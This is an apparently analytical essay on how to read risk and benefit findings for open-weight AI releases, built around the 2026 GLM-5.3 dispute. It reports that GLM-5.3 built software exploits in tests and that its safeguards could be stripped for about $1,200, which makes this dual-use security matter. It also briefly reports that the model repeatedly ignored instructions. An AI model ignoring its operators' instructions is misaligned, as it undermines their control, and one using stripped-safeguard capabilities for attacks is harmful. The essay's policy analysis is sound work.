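A finding of low marginal risk does not show that a developer should release a model. A new model might be about as good at hacking as the best open-weight model. Attackers can already download the older one, so publishing the new one would add little risk of cyberattacks. But that finding covers only cyberattacks, and the new model may be much better at virology. It may also offer defenders nothing new, in which case people would be accepting a small risk for no gain.

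High marginal risk does not show that a government should ban a model either, because marginal risk is the harm that release adds, and a ban might prevent only part of it. Suppose a foreign company has published a model that adds $20 million a year in expected harm to a country, $18 million of it from attackers who would ignore that country's laws. Banning the model there would prevent at most $2 million a year in harm. If local businesses and security teams would lose $3 million a year, the ban would do more harm than good. A ban by the developer's own government before release might have prevented most of the $20 million, so the same finding could support that ban but not the later one.

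People also treat a lack of evidence that a model is dangerous as evidence that it is safe. Kapoor and colleagues rated a study of spear-phishing as providing no evidence of marginal risk, and a reader asked why, since the study showed that language models help people write such emails. They answered that the study had not tested whether the emails would get past spam filters and other defences, or whether closed models were any safer. They made no claim about whether AI-written phishing works better than the ordinary kind. Their rating was only about what the study had tested, so it does not prove that phishing is harmless.

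The absence of reported harm after a release is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on how likely anyone was to notice the harm. Suppose someone thinks a release has a 50 per cent chance of causing serious harm, and that such harm would have a 30 per cent chance of producing public evidence within a month. After a month with no such evidence, their estimate of the chance of serious harm should fall only to about 41 per cent. If they instead had a year of careful monitoring that would detect such harm 90 per cent of the time, and it found nothing, their estimate should fall to about 9 per cent.

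### The dispute over GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and at first gave access only to trusted partners. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the model could help companies that wanted a cheaper way to scan their systems for hidden flaws, but would be a problem if criminals used it. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code, at the same time. After two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, the company published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use and modify them almost freely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026).

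Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the screening and monitoring, and can train away the refusals. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model.

Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, sets out the main results of Anthropic's analysis, which Fasano and colleagues published on 29 September. In one test, the models tried to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview on 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In another test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the target program in 4 per cent of them and Mythos Preview in 6 per cent, while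 GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold. Four successes against none would be thin evidence for this alone, but one of its researchers also set the model to work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several previously unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

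Supporters of open models replied in different ways. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to develop more of them, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Lambert thought people who worry about AI safety had exaggerated the danger. He quoted the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states. He also quoted Anthropic, which wrote that if such capabilities spread, the fallout "could be severe".

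Lambert expected more cybersecurity incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend. He called his opponents' warnings a falsifiable prediction, but they would be hard to falsify because it is unclear from either quotation how much harm would count as a disaster or as severe. On 30 October, Lambert admitted that he should have been more specific about what he meant by "fine". He had also written that a leak of Mythos would be bad for society, so he was making a claim about the size of the harm, not recommending that anyone publish the weights.

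Lambert's views on policy are clearer in an earlier article from July, *6 months to live for open models* (2026), where he warned that government action could make open models "a permanent second class citizen".

| | Claim about risk | Claim about benefit | Preferred choice | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | It can't control how people use the weights | Small security teams get advanced defensive tools | Publish after a two-week delay | More users for its models and its code-scanning service |
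| Anthropic | Weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do | Defenders can use the same capabilities | Give selected defenders a head start, as with Mythos Preview | Sells access to closed models that compete with open ones |
| Nvidia | Openness strengthens security | Openness speeds up innovation | Develop more open models in the US | Sells the chips that people use to run open models |
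| Lambert | More incidents, but no step change | Open models help to balance attack and defence | Avoid policies that disadvantage open models | Sells subscriptions to a newsletter about AI |

Z.ai and Anthropic agree about more than their announcements suggest. Z.ai accepts that it can't stop people from misusing the weights, and Anthropic accepts that defenders benefit from them. The companies prefer different choices, but neither has shown whether the harm from misuse or the benefit to defenders is larger.

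Anthropic's finding also combines two problems. A developer can improve weak safeguards, but it can't stop people from removing good ones once the weights are public. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. If stronger safeguards would have cost as little to remove, they would have stopped some casual misuse but not a determined criminal group. The evidence that simple techniques bypass the safeguards supports the view that Z.ai should have trained the model better, but the case against publishing the weights at all depends more on what the model can do without safeguards.

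Drawing a conclusion about openness from a risk-only finding also requires a standard that the tests can't supply. Anthropic has said that it supports open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) calls this statement ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If Anthropic applies its standard strictly, it won't support a dangerous model, however useful the model is. People who prefer to weigh benefits against risks could accept all of Anthropic's test results without accepting that risk limit.

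### Questions to ask about a risk finding

A reader should first check what the assessor compared the model with. The comparison with Mythos Preview shows how capable GLM-5.3 is. But few attackers could use Mythos Preview, so it is a poor baseline for measuring how much risk was added by publishing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.2 is a better baseline because attackers could already download it.

A baseline that seems reasonable can be wrong about a particular capability. In June 2026, the US government used an export control to restrict Anthropic's closed models Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that Chinese labs had put "comparable models in anyone's hands" at about the same time, including GLM-5.2. Uren (2026) also argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models had closed the gap. But GLM-5.2 never succeeded in the test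 of full hijacks that Anthropic later published. It was comparable to Mythos on some measures, but apparently not on the one that worried Anthropic most.

The closed alternative may also include protections outside the model. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that even a closed model can't be prevented from writing phishing emails, because only the link or attachment is malicious and the model doesn't see it. One reader pointed out that a company running a hosted service can see who is logged in and what else they have asked for. Comparing only the two models would leave out that protection.

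Readers can next check which harm and which actors the finding covers. Anthropic's two benchmarks measured how well GLM-5.3 builds exploits. The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks and found that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Neither result is evidence about biological weapons. The added risk also depends on the attacker. A state agency may already employ people who write exploits, and an amateur may be unable to run a model with 320 billion parameters. A criminal group with money for hardware but few specialists might gain the most.

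Findings also go out of date quickly. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model came out. Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. CAISI published its assessment of the new model on 17 September and ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The reports from Anthropic and Irregular came later. The weights were already public by then, so none of these findings could have changed Z.ai's decision to publish them. The findings could still help defenders prepare and help governments decide what to require before the next release.

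It matters who did the analysis, though a conflict of interest doesn't make a result wrong. Anthropic tested a competitor's model, and CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to lead. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 performed better than any other openly available model it had tested, which agrees with CAISI's ranking. Vonk took Anthropic's results seriously even though they count against his usual argument for running models on one's own machines. Together, these give better reason to believe that the model is unusually capable than Anthropic's report alone. But none of the tests measured harm, so they don't independently confirm that the model will cause a given amount of it.

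Finally, a reader should ask what else the decision requires. Consider a software company deciding whether its security team should use GLM-5.3. Attackers can download the model whatever the company does, so Anthropic's estimate of what they gain hardly affects the choice. The company needs to know how well the model finds flaws in the company's code and what it costs to run. It should also consider a different risk. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could matter a great deal if the company gives the model access to its systems.

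### When a paper covers only benefits

The OECD's 2026 discussion paper, *Benefits of AI openness*, has the opposite problem. It covers the economic and strategic benefits of openness and leaves risks for future research, according to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*. France, which held the G7 presidency, asked for the paper ahead of a meeting of digital ministers.

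The OECD compared 33 countries and found that those with more open-source AI activity have higher economic growth. It used contributions to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a proxy for openness. The relationship is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that openness caused the growth. Fast-growing economies may have more programmers with time and money to contribute. GitHub contributions also measure something much broader than publishing a model's weights, so the result can't show how much one more release would be worth.

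The paper also reports that open models at launch perform about 90 per cent as well as closed ones, often at a much lower price. This average can hide large differences on particular tasks. GLM-5.2, for example, scored zero in the hijacking test. If an open model lacks the one ability that an attacker or a defender needs, its average score is a poor guide to the risk or the benefit.

The OECD is open about the scope of its 2026 paper, whose abstract refers to "potential benefits" and to how openness "may affect" economic outcomes. The OECD's 2025 primer discussed both benefits and risks, so the 2026 paper doesn't mean that the OECD has stopped worrying about misuse. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues left benefits out of their framework, but that doesn't mean they consider open models worthless.

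The ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, cited the paper in their *Vision on AI Openness Opportunities and Shared Language*. They wrote that open-weight models and related software can have positive economic effects, including on GDP, and that future work would be needed to scope the risks. They acknowledged concerns about dual use, security flaws and supply chains, but did not estimate the size of these risks. Someone could therefore cite the document as evidence that the benefits are large and the risks unquantified, although this difference comes largely from what the ministers had asked people to study.

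The G7 document reserves "open weights" for models whose licence does not restrict use, and calls models with commercial or other restrictions "weights available". A benefit that depends on free commercial use may not exist for weights-available models, even if a newspaper calls both types "open".

### How a condition got lost

A finding can also change when someone else cites it. Tse and colleagues cite a sentence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* about when benefits may outweigh risks, but they leave out two conditions: that the models are "not capable enough to be dangerous", and that the answer depends on decision-makers' tolerance for risk. Their next sentence is about frontier open-weight models, which are the most likely to be dangerous.

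The omission has little effect on the rest of the framework, which doesn't treat benefits as enough to justify publishing a frontier model. But someone may quote the framework's paraphrase alone. A supporter of GLM-5.3 could then cite an international scientific report as support for the view that the benefits of such models may outweigh the risks, when the original sentence doesn't apply to a model with dangerous capabilities. For dangerous models, Bengio and colleagues advise developers to evaluate the risks before release, with additional tests because malicious users can fine-tune the model and remove its protections.

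Claims about risk can also lose their conditions when people repeat them. Fasano and colleagues based their finding about GLM-5.3's weak safeguards on simulated tests of simple techniques. Vonk's title shortens this to "no brakes", although his article gives a price for removing the model's safeguards, which implies that it has some. In both cases, the remedy is to check which models, conditions and tests the original sentence covers.

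### What no release assessment can settle

Some of the most important arguments about openness concern more than one release. According to Newsroom America, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Seger was also first author of the 2023 paper that recommended looking for alternatives to releasing some highly capable models, so she is unlikely to have overlooked the risks.

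This argument is hard to evaluate by assessing a single release, even if the assessment includes benefits. One more open model may have almost no effect on how many companies control AI, while ten years of open releases could change it a great deal. Small benefits can add up across releases just as small risks can. Even with a perfect estimate of the total effect, people would still have to decide how much concentration of power is too much.

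National competition raises similar problems, and US policy in 2026 has been mixed. The government restricted two closed American models in June. Axios reported that by mid-August the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as their capabilities approached those of closed ones. Yet the voluntary review the White House was planning that month would have exempted American open models. According to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, parts of the administration oppose open weights because of China but have not explicitly asked for a full ban.

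AI companies may be trying to influence the debate about openness. Axios quoted an anonymous source who claimed that every few months the leading AI companies or their allies press the administration to ban open-weight models. Lawfare repeated the claim, but it comes from only one source, so it deserves some caution.

Evidence that a Chinese open model is dangerous doesn't show which policy is best. Huang's preferred response, more American open models, would reduce reliance on Chinese ones but could also give attackers more models to download. Restricting American open models would leave GLM-5.3 available and might leave more of the market to Chinese developers. To choose between these policies, an official has to decide how much American leadership matters, and measuring GLM-5.3's hacking skills can't help with that decision.

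Tse and colleagues report that China's standards committee TC260 has recommended that developers and open-source communities work together more closely on disclosing the risks of open models, defining prohibited uses and clarifying security obligations. Baptista and Chen quote a comment describing China's risk management for open weights as increasingly sophisticated. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread the benefits of AI, and influence over it, beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs". Many countries would welcome this. It also suits Z.AI, which helped write the framework and would like those countries to use its models.

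An assessment also can't decide who should make the choice. Z.ai chose a two-week delay, and Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview. Both decisions affected people around the world who had no say in them. The US export control at least came from a government, but it too could affect people who can't vote in American elections.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that open weights are outside centralised control by design. People who want governments to be able to pause AI development see this as a danger, while people who distrust whoever would hold that power see it as protection. The two groups could agree on how much harm GLM-5.3 will do and still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop the next model.
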